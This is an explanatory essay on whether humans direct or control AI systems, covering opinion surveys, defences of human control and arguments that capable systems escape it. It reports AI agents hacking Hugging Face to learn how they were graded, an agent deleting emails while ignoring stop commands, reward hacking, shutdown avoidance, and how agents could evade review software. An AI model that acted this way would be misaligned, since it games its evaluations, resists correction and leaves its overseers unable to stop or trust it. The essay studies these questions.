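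Pew's 57% figure does not show that most Americans think AI is out of control. When an employer screens job applications with AI, for example, an applicant has no say in the matter, but the employer may be able to inspect, change and switch off the screening at any time. The applicant lacks control partly because the employer has so much of it. Pew's figure could therefore rise without anyone coming to believe that AI systems are harder to correct or stop.

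People who talk to voters about AI disagree over what voters take "loss of control" to mean. In the forum post *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a volunteer for the congressional candidate Alex Bores describes telling New Yorkers that people "could lose control over" AI. The volunteer was surprised that this worked and that about 90% of the voters stayed for the full conversation. One commenter doubts that the voters understood the phrase as the volunteer did. This commenter thinks most hostility to AI concerns its use by large companies, governments and employers, and that ordinary people take "loss of control" to mean their own lack of control over these institutions. Another commenter says the people they talk to mainly ask whether AI will take their jobs and whether it will take over the world, but take the question about jobs more seriously. These are all anecdotes,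 and nobody in the discussion describes asking voters what they meant.

A single person can also use both meanings of control. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people, and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His first remark was about machines that nobody can stop, and his second was about his own lack of influence. His main concern was losing his job.

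Suppose that 70 out of 100 respondents agree that people are losing control of AI. If 50 of them mean that companies use AI without asking people first, only 20 have expressed a view on whether people can still correct and stop the systems. The two groups would also want different remedies. A right to refuse AI screening might satisfy the 50, but it would not help anyone stop an agent that was deleting files. A politician who cited the 70% as support for better shutdown procedures would be misinterpreting most of those responses.

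In business, control often means ownership. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that 86% agree that full ownership and control of the AI systems, data and models they use should be a priority for their business. It also cites a Deloitte survey in which 66% of business and IT leaders were at least moderately concerned about relying on foreign-controlled AI infrastructure. Ownership gives a firm some powers, such as deciding when to replace a model. But even a firm that owns its model and servers outright may not learn until days later that its agent wrote to the wrong customers.

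The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked about almost the opposite concern, that AI will give humans too much control. In its July 2026 results, 39.7% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will let people control nature in ways they shouldn't.

Campaigners have reason to leave the meanings of control mixed. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. The message that worked with all of them began with present problems such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It then moved to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and finally to future catastrophes. Any part of this message may have persuaded a listener who ends up supporting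 safety rules.

### What AI researchers answer

Researchers have had more opportunity to give their reasons. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 of them about the future of AI and the risks from advanced systems. Gates picked 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations.

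During the interviews, Gates presented the researchers with two standard arguments. The first was that an advanced system may turn out to be misaligned. The second, about *instrumental incentives*, was that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The researchers were fairly evenly split on whether each argument was valid.

The most common objections to the second argument were that developers would not design a training objective (the measure that training improves) that created such incentives, and that humans or other AI systems would oversee the system and prevent the problem. Those who rejected the first argument similarly said that developers would choose suitable objectives, that tests would catch faults before release, or that the normal course of development would solve the problem. Some researchers added that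 people aren't perfectly aligned with each other either, and that perfect alignment isn't necessary.

The first reply about incentives relies on a well-chosen objective, which is a form of direction that developers settle before the system runs. The second relies on oversight, which is a means of control if the overseers can also intervene. Researchers who gave only the first reply expected that nobody would need to stop a system with a bad objective, so they were not claiming that anyone could.

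Gates held these interviews months before ChatGPT appeared, and 22% of the researchers thought humanity would never build the kind of AI they were discussing. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment, so many were probably responding to an argument they were hearing for the first time. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

Field (2025) used the interviews to design a survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field transcribed 42 of them, used a language model to extract the objections, and turned the most common ones into nine statements. Field then emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) responded. They rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For five of the statements, the table gives the share of all respondents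 who agreed and the average rating in each group.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
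| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The first of the nine statements is the only one about what people could do to a misbehaving system, and about a third of the experts agreed with it. Because the statement includes the word "always", somebody who thinks developers could switch off a misbehaving system nine times out of ten ought to disagree. The remaining 65% also include experts who chose the neutral answer, so not all of them think AI is beyond control. An expert could also agree with the statement while doubting that anyone would notice the bad behaviour in time.

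Field concludes that experts cluster into two viewpoints, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent", because certain answers tend to go together. Experts who agreed that people can always turn AI off were also more likely to call future AIs mere tools and to consider the risks overstated. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. At that minimum, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many experts could hold mixed views. The labels are reasonable names for two sets of beliefs, but the correlations don't show that the 111 experts fall into two groups.

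Experts who knew about safety research were also less likely to believe that AI can always be turned off. Among those familiar with *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed with that claim, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about the risks comes from not knowing this research. That may be so, but people who already worry about controlling AI are also more likely to read about it. The groups were also small. Only 23% of the sample, about 25 people, knew the concept well or fairly well, so the 15% represents three or four people. The safety researchers' averages are all consistent with a group of seven, most of whom came from a single fellowship programme.

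An earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found that 68% wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. It described safety partly as making systems "better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". That means making systems better at following directions, and researchers could want more of that work without having an opinion on whether an operator can stop a system that goes wrong.

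### A question that would separate direction from control

None of these questions asks respondents to distinguish between choosing an AI system's task and being able to correct or stop the system, and none asks whether people are in full control of AI today. Unless another survey has done so, the claim that many people infer that humans control AI because humans direct it is plausible but untested. A commenter on the canvasser's post predicts that a group of voters will emerge who use AI at work and feel that they are "doing just fine telling the AI what to do", but nobody has counted such voters.

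Researchers could test the inference with a story like the one about the shop owner's flight. Half of the respondents would read that the owner chose the agent's task, and half that a scheduling program did. In both versions, nobody could reach the agent for ten hours. Respondents would then say whether the agent was under human control during the flight. If more people in the first group said yes, they would be inferring control from the owner's choice of task, because nobody could stop the agent in either version.

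## The reasons for thinking humans are in full control

The view that people control AI systems has serious defenders, who rely on more than the fact that people choose a system's task. They repeatedly make five arguments, each of which depends on two premises.

| Argument | First premise | Second premise |
|---|---|---|
| People built it | AI systems are human products | People control what they build |
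| It acts only when asked | An AI system starts work only at a person's request | Whoever makes the request controls the work |
| It can be switched off | People can shut down any AI system | People control whatever they can shut down |
| It is a tool | AI systems want nothing | Only something with wants of its own can escape control |
| Earlier technologies stayed in hand | Institutions, law and engineering have kept powerful technologies under control | AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter |

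The first premises are mostly plausible for the systems people use today. The second premises cause most of the trouble.

### People built it

In an essay against what it calls AI panic, the Internet Governance Project, a research group that Milton Mueller leads at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that machines contain only what people put in them. It reasons that software is the set of instructions humans give to machines, and that humans also set the objectives.

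But training, not a programmer, sets the numbers inside an AI model, and the result can surprise its makers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Epic, which makes software for hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. Epic misjudged what the tool had learned, because it looked accurate in the company's tests, where it could partly infer the answer from the treatment. In hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alerts.

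Defenders can reply that people control many things they cannot fully explain. Scientists still don't completely understand how anaesthetic gases affect consciousness, but anaesthetists have worked with them for well over a century. Anaesthetists watch the patient's breathing and blood pressure, adjust the dose, and turn off the gas if something goes wrong. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) similarly accepts that AI models may stay opaque, but argues that people can limit what a system can do by restricting the information and resources that cross its boundary.

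The reply is good, but it gives up the original argument. The anaesthetist has control because of the monitor and the valve, no matter who made the gas. People who build an AI system have a chance to add equivalents of these, but they may not take it. So the fact that people built a system doesn't show that they direct or control it.

### It acts only when asked

Max Tegmark has asked what will happen once machines outsmart people at all tasks. In an essay, the Internet Governance Project answers that humans decide which tasks AI performs. This is a clear case of inferring control from direction, and the essay's own example shows what is wrong with that inference.

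In 2020 armed drones attacked soldiers in Libya's civil war. According to a United Nations report quoted in an essay by the Internet Governance Project, the drones' makers had programmed them to attack without a data connection to the operator. The Project concludes that the technology doesn't eliminate human control or responsibility, because people built the weapon and chose its target profile. It is right that people directed the drones and are responsible for them, but an operator with no connection to a drone can't call it back.

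Even the first premise is less secure than it looks. Karpathy's request to autoresearch led to 700 experiments that nobody requested individually. A scheduling program can also start an agent overnight, and one agent can give work to another. Every such chain probably starts with a person, but that person may not know the work is under way.

One remedy would be to make the system ask for permission at every step. Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known defenders of human control, reject this for most purposes because it would remove most of the benefit of automation. Either the reviewer would start approving actions without checking them, or a less careful competitor would win the business. They prefer methods between full delegation and constant approval, such as periodic audits, monitoring that alerts a person when something looks unusual, and systems that learn when to refer a decision to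 a person. They predict that controlling AI, and specifying exactly what it should do, will make up a growing share of human work.

They also admit that letting a system handle larger tasks from end to end will be "an ever-present temptation", and that doing so makes the system harder to follow and control. They expect the resulting risks to naturally limit this, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. That should hold where the firm that removes the controls also bears the harm from the errors, but it is much less likely to hold where customers or strangers bear it.

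Humans direct a system that acts only on request, at least at the start of the chain of events, but this doesn't show what anyone can do afterwards.

### It can be switched off

AI runs on machines that depend on people for power and maintenance and that, as the Internet Governance Project points out, have an on-off switch. This is the strongest of the short arguments for human control, because being able to stop a system is part of controlling it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that "kill switches" might attract very large majorities in the new US Congress.

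An off switch gives people control of an AI system only if five conditions hold. Someone must notice the problem in time and have the authority to act. The switch must work on every copy of the system. The people who depend on the system must be able to cope without it, and the system must not prevent anyone from shutting it down.

The hardest part of stopping an AI agent can be noticing that it needs to be stopped. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and, according to DT Next's *Loss of control*, roamed the internet unnoticed for days before it broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An off switch was no use during those days because nobody knew there was a reason to press it. The problem was foreseeable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that in exercises the institute ran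 in April and June 2025, built around an emergency at a leading AI laboratory, monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

A more ordinary difficulty is that staff may not feel authorised to stop a system. An engineer on the night shift may see odd behaviour but fear a reprimand for halting a service that turns out to be healthy. Waiting for a manager to wake up uses some of the time in which stopping would have helped.

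In July, OpenAI's agents reached the public internet but did not copy themselves out of the company's infrastructure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026). The numbers that make up the models stayed on OpenAI's computers, where its staff could shut the models down. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download loses this advantage, because it can't switch off other people's computers.

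How much harm it does to stop a system depends on what the system is used for. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, markets adopted new circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. A stock exchange can close for a few minutes without much harm, unlike an intensive care ward.

The last condition can fail with quite simple systems. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, describes a safety director at Meta who watched her AI agent delete her emails in bulk while it ignored her repeated commands to stop. She had noticed the problem, and it was her mailbox. But a command works only if the agent reads it and acts on it, whereas cutting off the agent's access to the mailbox would not have needed its cooperation.

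The Next Web's *Aligning the model was never going to govern it* cites a 1972 US Air Force study on the reference monitor, the component that decides whether a computer system may carry out an action. Its designers could trust it only if nobody could tamper with it, every access went through it, and it was small enough to verify completely. An advanced AI model meets none of these requirements, so a dependable stop mechanism has to be outside the model.

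Whether a system could talk people out of using the switch depends on how persuasive AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. They acknowledge that control is easier if they are right.

A switch works only if all five conditions hold, so it can be less reliable than any one of them. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 59% of the time. In practice the conditions are not independent, because a well-rehearsed team does better on several of them and a fast-moving emergency makes several harder to meet.

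### Switching off a hospital's sepsis warnings

Suppose a hospital with 400 patients uses a program that checks their records for signs of sepsis. It has worked well for three years, and the nurses no longer score patients by hand. About ten patients a week develop sepsis, and the program normally alerts the staff to eight of them. After a software update, it alerts them to three.

If the program gives no warning on a given night, staff can't tell from that alone whether it missed a case or the ward had no sepsis. If a committee compares warnings with diagnoses once a month, a fault may last four weeks. By then the program will have missed 20 patients it would have caught before the fault. An automatic count of the warnings might reveal the drop within a week or two, but only if someone has set it up.

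Suppose a ward doctor spots the fault sooner. She can disregard the scores on her own screen, but only the chief medical officer can suspend the program throughout the hospital, and only the supplier can undo the update. Even after a suspension, the software that assigns beds may go on using the last scores it received, which grow less accurate by the hour.

Without the program, nurses would have to score 400 patients every four hours. At five minutes each, this takes 200 hours a day, or 25 eight-hour shifts. If the hospital can't find nurses for those shifts, the chief medical officer has to choose between a program that catches three cases in ten and no systematic checks. Leaving the faulty program on may well be the right decision.

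The program cannot send messages or refuse commands, and the switch works. The hospital has still lost most of its control, because it can no longer do without the service.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state. Stopping everything would not make a ward full of sick people safe, so its fail-safe would have to be nurses who still know how to do the scoring. The hospital could keep them in practice by switching the program off one day a month and paying for the extra shifts. This would restore a good deal of control, but a hospital short of money may be unwilling to do it.

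The off switch establishes control over any system for which all five conditions hold. Someone who closes a chatbot on a phone meets them without thinking about it. When an organisation relies on a service, whether the conditions hold depends on its staffing, contracts and network design, which can't be determined by checking that the switch exists.

### It is a tool and wants nothing

If a machine has no wants, it has no reason of its own to resist its users. In an essay, the Internet Governance Project argues that only living things can value anything, so people have to tell a machine what to value and how much. To act against its program, the machine would have to become alive, meaning it would need physical autonomy, a survival instinct and the ability to reproduce. The project maintains that nobody is closer to building such a machine than anyone was in 1950.

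The engineer Eric Drexler makes a version of this argument that doesn't depend on what counts as alive. In a report he wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he describes AI as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a task, such as translation or the development of new services. The collection as a whole could reach a superintelligent level without containing any single system that pursues plans of its own. Agents would be one class of product, which developers could choose whether to build. He allows that systems can have tropisms, which are fixed tendencies like a plant's growth towards light, but he distinguishes these from a will.

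Whether a shutdown interferes with a program's task depends largely on whether the task has an end. Once a program has translated a contract, shutting it down doesn't affect the result. But a program with the task of keeping a translation agency profitable can always earn more by running longer, so a shutdown gets in the way. The standard argument about instrumental incentives applies mainly to open-ended tasks like this one, and most of Drexler's services perform tasks that end.

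A system can go wrong without wanting anything. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a program for a boat-racing game that learned to circle one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. An agent might likewise obstruct a shutdown if obstruction happened to be among the steps that earned it a good score in training. Experiments can test for such obstruction whether or not philosophers agree that the agent wants to survive.

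A limited goal also doesn't guarantee that an AI will use limited means to reach it. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Doing well on a test is a very limited goal. Drexler could fairly reply that the barrier around the agents' network access failed, and that restricting access is an essential part of his proposal. But in that case control comes from the restrictions rather than from the AI's lack of wants.

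Drexler says that his model reduces the difficulties of controlling a general-purpose agent but does not remove them, and that AI services could help people build dangerous agents. He also argued in 2019 that general-purpose agents offer no compelling value over a collection of services. Companies have since worked hard to sell agents, though most are still much narrower than the ones he had in mind.

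The tool argument gives some support to the claim that humans direct AI, because an aim that isn't the machine's own has to come from somewhere. But the boat example shows that the aim can come from a badly chosen score and be one that nobody intended. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't establish that humans are in control. It removes one obstacle to control, deliberate resistance by the machine, and the hospital's program shows how much can go wrong without such resistance.

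### Earlier technologies stayed in hand

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case for human control, comparing AI with electricity and other general-purpose technologies. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and think staying in control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They mean their view as a description of present AI, a prediction and a recommendation. They offer the prediction as the median outcome, not a certainty.

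Narayanan and Kapoor's main step is to separate an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that very capable systems will become powerful, so they try to make sure those systems are aligned. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably grow indefinitely, but they want to keep capable systems from becoming powerful. Their methods come from ordinary engineering and include circuit breakers, reversible actions, and "least privilege", the rule that a program gets access only to what its task requires. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many of the limits on an AI system lie outside it, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design.

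The journalist Timothy B. Lee has argued that intelligence alone gives little power. Much of the knowledge needed to run an economy is in people's heads and private databases. Persuasion depends on trust, and an AI system starts out without personal relationships. Even a million fast AI systems designing a rocket would need somebody to build the rocket and test whether their simulations had left out anything important.

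The other half of the case is historical. In the American garment, meatpacking, steamboat and mining industries, companies neglected safety until regulation made them, rather than other people, bear the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo has outlasted more aggressive rivals such as Cruise, which lost its licence. Nuclear weapons are a harder case, but The New York Times' *When AI goes rogue* (2026) recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on regulation despite their rivalry.

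The Internet Governance Project distinguishes three orders of control. First-order control keeps a single person or machine working toward its purpose, as when a guided missile homes in on its target. Second-order control arises among many people whose dealings create prices, laws and bureaucracies that none of them commands. Third-order control is public policy, through which people act together to change results they dislike. A society can therefore control a technology that most of its members can't influence or understand. But third-order control is indirect, and the people who exercise it have imperfect knowledge and interests of their own.

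It is also slow, and it often depends on learning from mistakes, which Tegmark thinks is too risky with AI. New York rewrote its factory safety laws only after the Triangle fire killed 146 garment workers in 1911. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe social media as a case that went worse, because the harms were hard to trace to particular products and regulators were slow to act.

Critics of the comparison doubt that AI belongs with the earlier technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson considers the possibility that AI systems will soon improve AI, and writes that cars changed the world but did not transform themselves into "fighter jets and coronaviruses". *AI is not normal technology* objects that a technology whose effects arrive gradually isn't necessarily continuous with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor answer worries like Thompson's by pointing again to the limits outside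 the system, which self-improvement would not remove. They concede in a footnote to the 2025 guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

Those outside limits are weakest where the surroundings are software. An agent that attacks computers doesn't need a factory or anyone's trust, and it doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor made this last point about human attackers in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), and they now single out cyberattacks as an urgent risk because agents can carry them out autonomously.

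Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their minds about other things as well. In the 2025 guide they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A year later, after the summer's incidents, they wrote that control "is not a solved problem" and called for research into better methods. They also said they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. The admission about development and testing matters a good deal for the argument. They had expected adoption to filter out dangerous behaviour, because a system would have to prove itself in minor roles before anyone trusted it with major ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so they had not yet gone through that filter.

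They still believe the framework has held up. In their view, known methods would have prevented the attack, and rogue behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. If dangerous abilities keep arriving this gradually, people will get warnings and can act on them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) also classes the attack as a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that arises from the ordinary workings of a complex, tightly connected system. That makes AI look more like earlier technologies, but it is not very reassuring, since Perrow thought added safety equipment could never prevent such accidents altogether.

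The historical argument shows that societies have controlled many powerful technologies, usually after a harmful delay. It supports the forecast that people can keep control of AI if they invest in doing so, but it doesn't establish that they have full control now. Narayanan and Kapoor no longer write as if keeping control will be easy.

### Whether people had control to lose

Edward Ashford Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, rejects the assumption, often shared by optimists and pessimists, that humans control how technology develops. In *Are We Losing Control?* (2022) he argues that technology develops less by intelligent design than by a Darwinian process in which humans are the agents of mutation. Engineers produce variations, and those that people adopt survive and spread. On his account, people have much less control over where technology goes than they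 think, and they never had the control they fear losing to AI.

Edward Lee is persuasive about the long run. Nobody decided that cities should fill up with cars, and no one person could have prevented it. Yet each car has a brake, and a driver whose brake fails has lost control of that car. Lee's claim is about the direction of technology as a whole and the five conditions for an off switch are about particular systems, so both can be true. His view gives no reason to worry less about whether people can stop a particular system.

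Other critics think talk of losing control is a political mistake. For the Internet Governance Project, it distracts from the people and organisations that deploy AI and from the rules and incentives that reward them for doing harm. *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) likens the fear to panic over Covid in its title. Some critics suspect self-interest. *For AI governance, hard laws over hollow words* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development in September 2026, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya remarked that a market leader who asks for a slowdown is also asking for an arrangement that protects its lead.

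A warning can benefit the person who gives it and still be true. Companies also benefit from saying that AI is under full control, because a public that believes this will demand fewer rules. Neither side's motives are evidence of whether anyone can stop a given system in time.

The criticism is much stronger when it concerns remedies. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defending against a superintelligence means concentrating power and putting AI under central control, while defending against people who misuse AI means spreading power more widely. The off switch involves the same conflict. A few companies can switch off every copy of the most capable models if only they hold them, but everyone else then depends on those companies' judgment and good faith. Letting anyone download the models keeps any company from having that much power, but it also means nobody can switch off all the copies.

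## The argument that people cannot control a faster and more capable system

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that would far surpass the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He held that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

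The proviso is hard to meet because people would be relying on the machine's own advice about how to control it. They would already need to know that it was docile, since a machine that wasn't could also offer advice. Good had not mentioned control in this connection in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). The important thing in that paper was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, which is direction rather than control, and whether the result was utopia or extermination depended on how the machines handled the problem.

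The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in *Technological Singularity* that a machine more capable than people would no more be their tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. His comparison leaves out the main advantage people would have, which is that they would build the machine and decide what it learns, as rabbits never did for humans.

### Wiener on machines that are too fast to correct

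Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave a warning that doesn't depend on ultraintelligence. He began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) by attacking the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Many people took this to mean that a machine must always remain open to human interference, which is close to what the Internet Governance Project argues today. Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program that used the record of its past games to adjust how it weighed the features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. He concluded that such machines escape their maker's "completely effective control". This overstates the case, because the programmer could still switch the machine off.

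Wiener's point about time has lasted better. He granted that people may in principle be able to understand everything a machine does, but said they may not manage it until long after the machine has finished. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because his body doesn't tell him what position he is in. He also described a bottle factory running at maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This can happen even if the factory isn't very fast, because the bottles pile up before the owner finds out that nobody is buying them.

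For machines that act too quickly and irrevocably to interrupt, Wiener recommended making sure that the purpose people put in is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". People who can't control such a machine have to rely on directing it well, and he doubted that they would always manage this. For example, a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war from war games might win by the games' rules but sacrifice the nation, if those rules did not match what the country wanted.

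*The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019) criticises each generation since the 1940s for rediscovering Wiener's problem and proposing much the same remedy, that engineers should specify tasks better, predict failures and limit the damage. It points out that Wiener's favourite fable, about a sorcerer's apprentice who can't stop an enchanted broom from fetching water, takes the designer's point of view rather than the operator's or user's. A better spell would help the apprentice but wouldn't give the other people in the house any say over the broom.

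### Aguirre's three arguments

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre applies this kind of warning to a superintelligence, which would be both faster than people and better at strategy. The numbered steps below reconstruct his three arguments and spell out some assumptions his summary leaves unstated.

One argument is that control leads to a conflict that people would lose:

1. A superintelligent agent will pursue goals in a wide range of situations.
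2. Some of those goals will differ from what people want, so human correction will get in their way.
3. To control the agent, people will therefore have to prevail against it.
4. The faster, more strategic and more capable party wins in the end, whatever constraints it starts under.
5. People will therefore lose control.

Another argument supposes that alignment is perfect and there is no conflict:

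1. To control a system, people must understand what it is doing and respond while a response still matters.
2. A superintelligence would think so fast, and with such complexity and depth, that people could not do this.
3. Nobody and nothing else could reliably do it for them.
4. Control would therefore be impossible or meaningless, even over a superintelligence that meant well.

Aguirre illustrates this with a chief executive who lives at one fiftieth of her company's speed. In Clark's retelling, several working weeks pass at the company while she sleeps. At that ratio, eight hours of sleep is 400 hours for the staff, or ten 40-hour weeks. If a supplier needs an answer within two company days, she has less than an hour to give it. Her well-meaning staff find ways to work around her because they can't get anything done otherwise. She could forbid them to act while she sleeps, but the company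 would stand idle for weeks at a time and a rival without such a rule would overtake it.

The third argument is about the society in which people are developing AI:

1. Companies and states are racing one another, and economic pressure pushes them to delegate more to AI.
2. AI systems may become able to spread on their own, after which nobody could recall them.
3. Robust control measures are slow and expensive, so people under such pressure will weaken them or leave them out.
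4. Control will therefore fail in practice, even if it is technically possible.

Aguirre allows that developers might in theory reach a controlled superintelligence through formally verified systems, which are mathematically proven to behave as specified, if they took extreme care and expanded capabilities gradually. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of present priorities.

### Delay and review in figures

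An agent's speed is a problem when its errors can grow large between checks. Suppose that an agent places a company's orders and makes an error that doubles every 10 minutes, because each wrong order sets off another. A supervisor who checks once an hour finds the error after six doublings, when it is 64 times its original size. Checking every 20 minutes would catch it at four times its original size. If the agent worked five times as fast, the error would double every two minutes, and an hourly check would come after 30 doublings. The error would then be about a billion times its original size, if there were enough orders for it to keep growing.

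Some errors grow more slowly. An error that adds its original size again every 10 minutes is seven times as large after an hour, and the supervisor can probably correct it. Speed is most dangerous when errors compound or when nobody can undo them. An agent that couldn't send letters could draft a million of them in an hour without doing any harm.

The volume of work also makes review difficult. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a minute and a reviewer can judge 2 of them, or 0.2%. If 100 of the agent's actions are bad and the reviewer picks at random, the chance of seeing at least one is about 18% (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). Fifteen reviewers would judge 3% of the actions and have about a 95% chance of seeing a bad one. They would still miss about 97 of the 100, but seeing one might be enough to make them halt the agent. If the agent takes only one bad action and it is disastrous, the fifteen reviewers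 have a 3% chance of seeing it, and the company would need 500 reviewers to be sure of seeing it.

Software can improve these odds by choosing which actions the reviewer sees. If it makes each bad action ten times as likely to reach the single reviewer, the chance of seeing at least one rises from 18% to about 87%. But an agent that had learned to avoid what the software flags might make its bad actions half as likely to be reviewed as they would be without the software, and the chance would fall to about 10%. The software can therefore be good at finding accidents but bad at finding actions that an agent conceals.

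### Ashby's law and the limits of proof

W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a limit that applies however quickly a controller acts. Let *D* be the number of different disturbances that can occur, *R* the number of responses available to the controller, and *O* the number of different outcomes that remain when the controller does as well as possible. If any two disturbances lead to different outcomes whenever the controller gives them the same response, then

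*O* ≥ *D*/*R*.

This is because at least one response must be used for *D*/*R* or more disturbances, and each of those disturbances leads to a different outcome.

Suppose a hut has a heater that is either on or off, and that makes the hut 20 degrees warmer than the air outside when it is on. On eight nights, the outside temperature is −15, −10, −5, 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 degrees. If the owner heats the hut on the four coldest nights, the indoor temperature is 5, 10, 15 or 20 degrees on those nights, and it takes the same four values on the other nights. Eight disturbances and two responses leave at least four outcomes, so no other way of using the heater can produce fewer. To keep the hut at the same temperature every night, the owner would need eight settings.

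A superintelligence could presumably act in far more ways than its overseers have ways to respond, which seems to put it beyond control. Chin and colleagues add that a controller can lack reach, meaning it can't get to where something is going wrong.

But the law applies only to outcomes that the controller needs to tell apart. If the hut's owner only wants to stop the pipes from freezing, any temperature above zero will do, so one response, leaving the heater on every night, deals with all eight disturbances. People who rely on an AI agent may similarly care about only a few things, such as whether anyone gets hurt and whether the accounts balance. However, some of the things they care about are hard to measure, and a very capable system has many ways to damage what nobody is measuring.

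An operator can also reduce the number of disturbances instead of adding responses. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) lists methods that the philosopher Nick Bostrom collected for limiting what a superintelligence can do. They include "boxing", which confines it physically or restricts the information it exchanges, and "stunting", which runs it on inferior hardware. Stunting directly answers Wiener's argument, because a machine's owners partly choose how fast it runs. Both methods also make the system less useful.

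Other machines can supply the variety that people lack, as a thermostat does for a homeowner who is asleep. A program can check all 1,000 actions a minute, so people need to control only the program. *The Control Problem* objects that control requires feedback, and that the outside world contains more interactions than any finite machine can measure. It concludes that even an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work, could not fully control its own effects. That may be true of all its effects, but a system can control a particular effect without measuring every interaction, as a thermostat controls a room's temperature without measuring every molecule in it.

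*Superintelligence cannot be contained* bases its argument on the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. A perfect safety checker, one that could tell whether any program would ever harm people, could be used to do this. Someone could take any harmless program and add an instruction to do harm once it had finished. The checker would classify the combined program as harmful exactly when the original program stops, so it would solve the problem Turing proved no program can solve, and therefore cannot exist.

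The proof rules out a checker that gives a correct answer about every possible program, but not one that sometimes answers "don't know". A cautious operator could refuse to run any program that such a checker had not cleared. Aguirre leaves roughly this option open with formally verified systems. But the checker might never clear the systems that people most want to use.

### Why a capable system might resist correction

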